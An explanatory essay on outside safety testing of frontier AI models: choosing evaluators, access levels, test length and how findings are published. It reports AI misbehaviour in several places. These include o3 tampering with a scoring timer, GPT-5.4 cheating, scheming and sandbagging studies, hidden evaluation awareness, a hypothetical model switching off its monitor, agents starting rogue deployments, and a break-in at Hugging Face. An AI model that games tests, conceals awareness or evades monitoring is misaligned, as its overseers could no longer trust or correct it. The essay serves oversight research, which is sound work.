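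In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legal obligation to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives some of the proposed terms. Each company would have tested models that the other already sold, but not unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies then abandoned the deal for reasons that remain unknown.

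Ehsan suggests several possible obstacles. A rival could learn where a model's safeguards fail, or use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a competitor could also damage the developer's case in court if it released the model anyway and the model then hurt someone. The first two worries seem weaker under the proposed terms, since any paying customer could already query the same models. The legal worry is more serious because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid any outside tester who puts findings in writing.

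Even a signed deal would not have covered a model before its release, when a warning is most useful. A rival might also exaggerate a flaw to win customers, or go easy on a competitor that is about to test its model in return. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, keeping smaller firms out without making anyone much safer. Rival testing is probably most useful as an addition to other tests, with both companies publishing their methods so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

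### When the developer doesn't name the evaluator

Readers can weigh these conflicts only if the developer says who did the testing. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned tests by independent external groups but didn't name them. When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it named several, including UK AISI and Apollo Research. The change shows a large developer can name at least some of its evaluators without obvious harm.

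Developers may have good reasons for not naming an evaluator. A specialist in biological weapons may not want to attract attention, and a government may ask for discretion. Evaluators can also keep their relationships with developers confidential. METR includes these relationships in the information it sorts by confidentiality level, although the lowest level is public.

Anonymity also makes evaluation shopping almost impossible to detect. Suppose a developer thanks "external experts" in the system cards for two successive models. Readers could not tell whether the same firm tested both models or the developer replaced a strict firm with a lenient one. If individual testers need protection, the developer can name the organisation without naming its staff. If even that is too risky, it can at least state how many organisations took part, what kind they were and whether any had tested the previous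 model.

### Questions to ask about a choice of evaluator

Anyone who commissions an evaluation should be able to answer the following questions, and anyone who reads one should look for the answers.

- Who chose the evaluator, and from which candidates? If a candidate declined, was it because of the terms?
- Has the evaluator tested this developer's models before? If the developer has replaced an earlier evaluator, who ended the relationship, and what had that evaluator last reported?
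- Is the evaluator qualified to test for this particular danger? A good record in hacking tests says little about skill in biology.
- Who pays, how much, and when? A fee that the developer can withhold after seeing the findings is the most worrying kind.
- What else passes between the two? This includes free computing, joint sales, investments and purchases of the developer's products.
- How much would the evaluator lose if the developer never worked with it again? For a large company, the answer should cover the unit that does the testing as well as the whole firm.
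- Which members of the evaluation team have worked for the developer, own shares in it or have close family there, and did they help to write the conclusions?
- Has the evaluator ever published a finding that this developer disliked, and did the developer hire it again afterwards?

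## Deciding what the evaluator may see

After choosing an evaluator, a developer decides how much of the model and the company the evaluator may see. Too little access makes a model look safer than it is. In the earlier invented example, a single clean report left a 5 percent chance that the model was dangerous. If poor access cuts the evaluator's catch rate from 80 to 40 percent, that chance rises to 14 percent, which is higher than if the developer could pick one clean report from three well-equipped evaluators.

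### From ordinary queries to the company's staff

An evaluator with the least access can only send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. This shows how the product behaves with its refusals and filters in place, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Suppose an evaluator gives Northfield's model 100 hacking tasks. The model refuses 90 and completes two of the other ten. The evaluator can truthfully report a 2 percent success rate, even if the model would complete 30 tasks without its refusals.

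The next step is therefore a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse, with its input and output filters switched off. With access to the chain of thought as well, the evaluator can sometimes tell whether a wrong answer came from inability, a disguised refusal or sandbagging.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't, so it gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

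Model internals include weights, the values the network learned in training, and activations, the temporary values it computes while producing an answer. An evaluator who can read activations can build a detector, called a probe, for patterns associated with lying or with recognising a test. More limited access provides only log-probabilities, which express how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. An evaluator can use these to estimate how often a rare answer would appear, without asking the same question thousands of times.

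Training records show how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model might scheme visibly midway through training and hide it by the end. Outsiders could test earlier checkpoints, inspect the training data and review what the developer changed when something went wrong. A developer that keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning may end up with a model whose chain of thought reveals nothing. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and it hopes to carry out these assessments itself. But the effort of checking earlier checkpoints is small compared with the harm that could come from missing a scheming model.

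Evaluators need to interview staff, read internal documents and test live systems to answer questions about the company, such as whether anyone responds to an alert about a misbehaving AI agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. The pilot found several previously unknown weaknesses that querying a model would not have revealed.

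By January 2026, few outsiders had been given that much access. Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview, plus some unpublished documents and private assurances from companies.

### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have.

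The paper distinguishes four depths of model access. An evaluator may have no access before release, black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (a partial view of the internals, plus fine-tuning) or white-box access (full use of the internals). The developer can also disclose information about training data, deployment settings, its own test results and safety measures, each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive detail. The paper combines model access and information into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including the one before.

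| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model selects words, log-probabilities, filter responses | Activations, raw word scores, gradients (how changes inside the model would affect its output), fine-tuning with a custom training objective, full access to filters |
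| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, topics with both harmful and harmless uses, areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training, the model's intended behaviour | Nothing | Detailed contents, selection methods, safety precautions |
| Deployment | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data, settings used when the model runs | Design of the software around the model |
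| Developer's own tests | Statements about results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts, analysis of safeguards |
| Safety measures | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on employee access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when a release depends on the result. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice.

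Even AL1 gives much more access than an ordinary customer account. An evaluator with AL1 can support the claim that "without refusals or filters, the model completed 30 of our 100 hacking tasks", but not the claim that an attacker couldn't do better, because fine-tuning might raise the score.

AL2 can support the claim that the model stayed below a danger threshold even after the evaluator trained it on similar tasks. It can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because the evaluator would probably have to guess the trigger.

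With AL3, an evaluator can look inside the model for a backdoor, or report how often a probe found signs that the model had recognised a test. The evaluator still can't show that the developer would notice if the model misbehaved in use, because that depends on staff and monitoring systems, which the levels barely cover. When the paper appeared, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

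The labels are already causing confusion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2. An evaluator should therefore list what it received instead of writing only "AL1 access".

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internals to detect it.

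Some models mention in their chain of thought that they may be in a test. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo removed such remarks from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When Apollo inserted such remarks instead, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator who could only send queries would have seen the 13.2 percent rate and could not have discovered that it rose when the remarks were removed.

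A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for written awareness. When it suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside evaluators who had only the chain of thought could not have run either check.

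Apollo Research asks for access to at least the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it wants outsiders to get every kind of access the developer's own tests relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

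The case is strong for claims about deception, because the evaluator may need to distrust a model's good behaviour during a test. It is weaker for claims about ability, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. The o3 experiment also required Apollo to edit the model's reasoning, not to read its activations, so it supports a more modest kind of access than the title suggests. Probes can also be wrong, so 6.5 percent is only an estimate.

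Seeing a model's chain of thought can change how an evaluator interprets a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when high scores might block its release. The model's correct answers were reassuring, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52 percent of those trials and in none of the comparison trials.

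### Obstacles during the test

An evaluator who is granted generous access on paper may still be unable to run enough trials. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage cap. If a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of trials, an evaluator who can run only 50 trials has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it. With 500 trials, the chance is less than 1 percent.

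Usage caps can also cut attempts short. When UK AISI raised a model's limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising at the limit as a lower bound on the model's ability. Refusals by the model also lower scores, so OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many trials refusals affected.

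Technical faults usually make a model look safer too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability in the services that provide access to models as the biggest source of errors in benchmarking generally. If the connection drops during a hacking task, the software may record a failure, which understates the model's skill. In a test for misbehaviour, a crash may count as good behaviour because the model never had the chance to misbehave. Evaluators should rerun these trials or leave them out, and report how many there were.

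Models can change between the test and the release, so a test can overstate or understate the danger of the released model. Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It later found that the released version schemed about half as often when the instructions gave it no particular goal, although the rate did not change significantly when they pushed it strongly towards one. Applying the early result to the released model would therefore have overstated some of the danger. If the developer updates the model partway through a test, the score combines results from two models. To avoid these problems, the developer can keep one version fixed for the test, and the evaluator can repeat a sample of trials on the released model.

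A lack of access can also limit an investigation after something has gone wrong. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, they could study logs but couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't rerun it under different conditions to find out why it acted as it did. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

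Better access can also make a model look less dangerous. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them. When METR stopped counting those successes, its estimate fell to about six hours.

### What developers risk

Developers worry most about theft of the weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model without its safeguards. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Trade secrets can also leak in less obvious ways. A rival could use large amounts of the model's raw reasoning to train an imitation, and an evaluator that works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another.

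Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 online article, quotes Anthropic as saying that its work with METR required "significant science and engineering support". The article questions why sharing ordinary query access would be so hard.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts to rate the security risks of each type of access. Google supported the project, and staff from AI companies took part. The experts rated queries and evaluation results as the least risky overall. They judged that letting evaluators read a model's internals carried a high risk of theft, and that letting them change those internals was the most dangerous. The ratings are based on expert judgement rather than counts of past incidents.

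The RUSI paper describes practical protections against these risks. Evaluators can work in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment from which they can't export the weights. Developers can require strong login checks, vet staff, record sessions and set accounts to expire automatically. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest using common standards and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

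Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit into a sentence. Training data is mostly the first kind, so a developer can let evaluators study it on company computers and limit how much of it they can take away. A clever training method is the second kind. No technical control can make an evaluator forget it, so the main protection is a confidentiality agreement. A cautious developer could start by sharing data from an old training run, or the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently. It could also run the evaluator's grading instructions on the data in-house and return only the scores, though the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run them properly.

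### Which limits security justifies

Security justifies keeping the weights on the developer's computers, and evaluators rarely need their own copy. It also justifies vetting evaluators, logging their activity, and limiting access to the most valuable training methods to a few named people. It is a poor reason to refuse a vetted evaluator a helpful-only model or the model's raw reasoning, because the developer can host both on its own computers and monitor how they are used. A low usage cap probably reduces computing costs more often than it protects confidential information.

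Fine-tuning is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they consider "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues class it as a way to change a model's internals, the category they rate as most dangerous. Much of this disagreement disappears if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, which the developer then deletes, because the evaluator can't tamper with the model that customers use. The evaluator could still misuse the copy during the test, so a developer can reasonably offer fine-tuning only to evaluators with good security.

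Activations and log-probabilities can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, so a developer may reasonably insist that evaluators study them on site. Refusing access altogether is hard to defend if the developer's own staff used the same data to conclude that the model was safe. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any further request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator that reason.

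### What to write when the developer refuses

Suppose Northfield claims that its new model never sabotages code, even when the model has no sign that anyone is checking. To test this, an evaluator needs a fixed version of the model, its raw reasoning and enough trials to catch rare sabotage. The model may also recognize that it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning, so the evaluator needs a way to detect or suppress that awareness. This requires access to the model's activations or to a tool that Northfield operates. Northfield grants everything except this access.

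The evaluator could write that it "found no evidence of sabotage", which would be true but would leave readers thinking that it had confirmed the claim. Apollo chose narrower words for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, it found no evidence of a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". That compares the model with others and doesn't call any of them safe. Northfield's evaluator should be just as precise about the missing access:

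> We observed no sabotage in 2,000 trials of the version that Northfield supplied on 3 March. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 340 of those trials. We asked for access to the model's activations to look for unwritten signs that it had recognised a test. Northfield refused, citing trade secrets. We therefore don't know whether the model would behave the same way outside a test, and our results do not confirm Northfield's claim.

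Unless its contract allows it, an evaluator cannot publish what it asked for and what the developer refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

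## Deciding how long the evaluator has

If a developer gives an evaluator generous access but only a few days to use it, the test may still be shallow. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators on a short schedule can rarely use extra documents about a model, and that deeper access usually takes longer to exploit.

### How evaluators spend the time

An evaluator first connects its testing software to the developer's systems and checks that the model can use the tools it needs. The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator watches the model attempt some tasks, works out why it fails, changes the prompts or tools, and tries again. The runs that count begin only after this. Afterwards, staff read the transcripts to check whether the model really succeeded or failed, rerun anything that broke, and write the report.

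According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software around the model or repeat failed runs. Instead, they use standard tests and basic prompts, which mostly reveal obvious problems. An attacker has no such deadline and can keep improving a method for months after release, so a short test usually understates what the model can do.

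METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. A little work on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, substantially raised the model's performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities.

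Reading transcripts is slow too. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each one, 300 transcripts take 150 hours, or almost four weeks of full-time work for one person. An evaluator that skips this step can miss cheating like GPT-5.4's.

### How many runs fit into a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often Northfield's model sabotages code, and sees no sabotage in *n* independent runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about

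3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95 percent upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

If each run takes eight hours and the evaluator can do 20 at once, it completes 60 a day. Five days of continuous testing allow 300 runs and an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate of sabotage. Twenty-eight days allow 1,680 runs and a bound of about 0.18 percent. If customers give the model 100,000 such tasks a day, the five-day result is compatible with up to 1,000 acts of sabotage a day and the 28-day result with up to about 180.

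These figures assume that runs begin in the first hour and continue until the last. If set-up takes two days, and reading and writing take two more, a five-day test leaves one day for runs, enough for 60 runs and a bound of 5 percent. A 28-day test with the same four days taken out leaves 24 days, enough for 1,440 runs and a bound of 0.21 percent. The 28-day test is less than six times as long, but its bound is 24 times as tight.

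Longer tasks make short evaluations even weaker. If each run takes 24 hours, five full days allow only 100 runs and a bound of 3 percent. This problem grows as models take on longer work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator could reach 300 runs by repeating ten tasks 30 times each, but that would reveal little about how the model performs on other tasks. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* acknowledges a similar weakness in its own results. OpenAI's method captures how much performance varies on the same problem, but not all of the variation between problems, so the margins of error can be too narrow, especially for success rates near 0 or 100 percent.

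The biggest omission is elicitation. In a hacking test, 300 failed attempts show that the model rarely succeeds with the tools the evaluator gave it. If better tools would raise its success rate to 20 percent, another 1,380 runs with the old tools would only make the evaluator more confident in an estimate that is too low.

A developer can make up for a short evaluation period by giving the evaluator more computing power, but only if the number of runs is what takes the time. The evaluator could finish all 1,680 runs in five days by doing 112 at once instead of 20. Elicitation is harder to speed up, because each improvement depends on what the evaluator learned from the last attempt.

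The developer can speed up elicitation by sharing what it already knows. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, it wanted to be sure it wasn't dramatically underestimating the model. Many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR hadn't missed any elicitation techniques. Asking the developer is much faster than searching for techniques independently, but the evaluator's conclusion then depends partly on the developer's word.

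### METR's fifteen days with o3

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of the models over 15 days. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50 percent reliability, which was better than it had projected from earlier models.

METR thought its scores for an OpenAI model might be too low and that more elicitation could raise them. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR described the testing time as relatively short and said "we only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds".

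METR did have time to find that o3 cheated in about 1 percent of its attempts. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs of that task, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR counted attempts that succeeded by cheating as failures.

METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging might not have been visible there. A longer test with the same access would probably not have settled the question, because METR would have needed to see the model's internal reasoning.

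OpenAI's system card reported both METR's above-trend estimate and the cheating, but the short test still left readers with a number that METR itself expected to be too low.

### The Financial Times report

That same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

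The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. It also relays a complaint that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to see whether they could help with misuse such as making biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable ones. Another complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then developed them further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

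OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The contrast between six months and a few days may exaggerate the change. Six months seems to cover the whole effort on GPT-4, while a few days is what some testers got for o3. METR had 15 days, which is short but longer than "just days" suggests. OpenAI's system card, published later that month, also answers some of the criticism. OpenAI had trained a helpful-only version of o3, run automated tests on the versions it meant to release, and given outside evaluators those versions and earlier checkpoints.

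But in its reply, OpenAI defends the faster schedule more than it disputes it. Automation speeds up the runs and some of the grading, though it helps less with the slow work of finding out what a model could do with better tools. The GPT-4 tester's two months would have mattered for that work.

### Whether evaluators now get more time

The few periods that are public give no sign that ordinary tests before release have become longer.

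| Date | What the evaluator tested | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | About 10 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside evaluators | 1 week |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| From November 2026 | OpenAI models during training, testing and internal use | Apollo Research | 4 months |

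Charnock and colleagues, the source of the figures for the Claude models, noted in January 2026 that some recent evaluations had run longer, but that evaluators still tended to get days rather than weeks. The testers who spoke to Axios that July said much the same. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that METR, Apollo and CAISI lack the time for rigorous tests.

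The last row covers a different kind of evaluation, in which Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI to examine how its models develop and how the company uses them. A few evaluators have therefore gained much more time, but there is no evidence that the usual test before a release has changed. Developers could show whether it has by publishing the start and end dates of every outside test in their system cards.

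### The European benchmark

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, commits developers that sign it to giving their evaluators enough time "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. As an example, it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. The provision covers both a developer's own testers and independent outside ones.

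Charnock and colleagues call the 20 days a requirement, but the wording allows a developer to argue that a particular test needs less time. The Code also lets developers skip outside testing if a model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator.

Twenty business days are four weeks, the longer period in the sabotage example. METR had 15 days with o3, about half as long, before the Code existed. Apollo and UK AISI had at most a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after the Code appeared. That doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, but it is far short of the four weeks in the example.

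### When the clock should start

The Code's example gives the length of the testing period but not when it starts, and a developer can use up much of the period before useful testing begins. Suppose Northfield announces a 20-day test. The connection doesn't work properly until the fourth day, and on the thirteenth Northfield replaces the checkpoint with a better one. Northfield can still report "20 days of external testing" in its system card, although the evaluator had only eight days, counting the thirteenth, with the version that customers will use.

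A fairer evaluation period would start when the evaluator has working access to a version close to the planned release, and would exclude outages. If the developer then changed the model substantially, the evaluator would get extra days to repeat its most important tests. The developer can save time by supplying an older checkpoint beforehand, so the evaluator can finish its set-up and some of its elicitation early.

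### Dangers that arise before the final checkpoint

Even a long test can start too late. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from a developer's own use of a model, often long before release. A misaligned model could run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. A longer final test also wouldn't eliminate evaluation awareness or show whether the company's monitoring works.

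The first point is hard to dispute, since a test in June can't prevent an accident in March. But an outside evaluator might not have caught the problem in March, because evaluators can miss things in an early checkpoint.

Apollo Research also says that a final test for scheming would fail if the model were good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning were too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do in other situations. If either condition is missing, the test could still detect the scheming. Nobody knows how soon models will meet both conditions.

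Testing during training can run alongside the developer's work, so it needn't delay the release. In the simplest version, an evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on successive checkpoints and returns the transcripts. But the evaluator then can't follow up on a surprising answer, so direct access is better. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI plans to give METR direct access to checkpoints from its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

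Early tests can't replace the final one, since the released model may have abilities that no earlier checkpoint had. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing whenever risk may have risen meaningfully. That could happen during training, when a model outperforms the best existing models on general tests. It could also happen after release, when the developer adds a tool such as web search or lets customers fine-tune the model, or when outside researchers find new ways to draw out its abilities.

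### The case for speed

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep tests short. A long test takes staff time and can delay a launch while rivals catch up. The *Financial Times*' sources attributed OpenAI's haste to competition from companies including Meta, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that tests less, which would not improve safety. Delay can also keep customers on an older model with weaker safeguards.

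These reasons are strongest for minor updates. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models that have reached or are close to a dangerous level of ability, so developers could save the longest tests for those. The developer usually decides which models qualify, and that decision also requires some testing.

With a staged release, a developer can earn money from a model before all the tests are finished. The developer first opens the model to a small group of customers it can monitor, keeps the riskiest features switched off, and removes the limits as results come in. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A staged release also doesn't address dangers from the developer's own use of the model.

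Testing can also continue after a full launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it. They want reports to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. For this to work, evaluators would need to keep their special access after launch.

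Testing after launch gives the developer more reason to dismiss a bad result, because withdrawing a popular product costs more than delaying it. The developer can reduce that temptation by committing in advance to how it will respond. Northfield, for example, could launch its model without the tools most useful for hacking, give the evaluator another four weeks, and announce before the launch what success rate in the hacking tests would keep those tools switched off.

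## Reviewing, redacting and publishing the findings

After testing, what the public learns depends on who writes the report and who must approve it. Suppose an evaluator watched Northfield's model do 400 tasks under a monitoring program. In 12 of them the model switched the program off, and in 9 of those its chain of thought showed that it knew this was forbidden. The public could learn all of this, part of it or none of it.

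### Four routes to the public

Readers usually learn most when the evaluator publishes a report under its own name. The developer normally reviews the report first and may object to material that readers need to judge the finding for themselves. Northfield, for example, might not want the evaluator to quote the chain of thought, because it shows how an unreleased model reasons. Without those quotes, readers would learn that the model switched off the monitor in 3 percent of tasks, but not that it usually did so after reasoning that it shouldn't.

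METR's published report on GPT-5 omits some material of this kind. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts on LessWrong: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist", and some background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions.

The second route is a summary by the developer, usually in the system card. Northfield could write that "an external evaluator observed occasional interference with monitoring, which we have since addressed". That may be true, but it leaves out how often the interference happened, the evidence that the model knew the rule, and the evaluator's opinion of the fix. Some summaries do include unfavorable findings, such as OpenAI's system card for o3, which included METR's finding that the model cheated.

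Under the third arrangement, the evaluator writes a full private report and the public gets an extract. A developer will share more secrets this way, so the evaluator's conclusion may be better informed. But if the extract says only that the risk of sabotage is "low", readers can't check how the evaluator got there. An extract can also sound more certain than the private text. METR made this complaint about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

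Finally, the developer may publish nothing and bar the evaluator from publishing. Dye's argument about company managers also applies to developers. Silence harms them least when readers don't know that anyone ran a test. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, offered developers "findings remain internal" as a possible answer. Neither OpenAI nor the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose it, though a company that had withheld findings would have had little reason to say so.

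### The terms developers say they offer

Later in 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, relying partly on the companies' own answers.

| Developer | Evaluator's own report on tests before release | Developer's account of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed after review and possible redaction | Its own summary |
| OpenAI | Allowed with prior approval | Its own summary, which the evaluator sees first, or agreed excerpts; OpenAI has the final say |
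| Google DeepMind | No terms given | Google's staff rate how serious the findings are and write the report |
| xAI | Allowed after review and possible redaction | No terms given |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Allowed without approval once the model is out | No terms given |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | No outside testing mentioned | No outside testing mentioned |

Z.ai's terms look the most generous. In the earlier survey, it ticked the option promising to reproduce an independent report without redactions. But it wrote that it "intended" to share its model with certain organisations it preferred not to name, so outsiders could not tell whether any evaluator had used these freedoms. It later named one partner, a research academy that belongs to a Chinese government ministry.

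Google let outside evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro choose their own methods. The evaluators then gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's own experts decided how severe each problem was. The public saw only Google's judgment of severity, though two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it shows a minor lapse or a serious danger.

OpenAI told the Institute that evaluators who test a released model on their own may publish without OpenAI's approval. Any customer can do that, so it adds little. For tests before release, the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published define a "non-public model" as any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the date on which the evaluator wants to publish. Even after a model launches, evaluators therefore still need approval to publish findings about its earlier checkpoints, or about a helpful-only version that OpenAI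 never releases. Evaluators often learn the most from these versions, so better access can leave more of their findings subject to OpenAI's approval.

In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the model will usually be obsolete, though the findings could still help researchers check whether earlier safety claims were sound. The excerpts are only illustrative, so some evaluators may have better terms.

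A developer may also use its rights sparingly. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) described an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or soften its tone because of the review. It still warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

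The footnote is good evidence that OpenAI behaved well in this case. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's reviews in general, because readers see such footnotes only on reports that OpenAI has approved.

### METR's report on four developers

METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published in May. The report assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the raw chain of thought. Each also shared unpublished information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving.

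METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could ask METR to present some of them anonymously. METR used the approved facts and public evidence to write a single report on all four companies. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

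METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. No company could stop METR from publishing that conclusion, although each controlled some of the evidence for it.

A company could also leave the project at any time before it approved the use of any of its facts, and METR would not tell the public that the company had left. The four named companies all stayed, but readers can't rule out that a fifth joined, disliked its private report and left.

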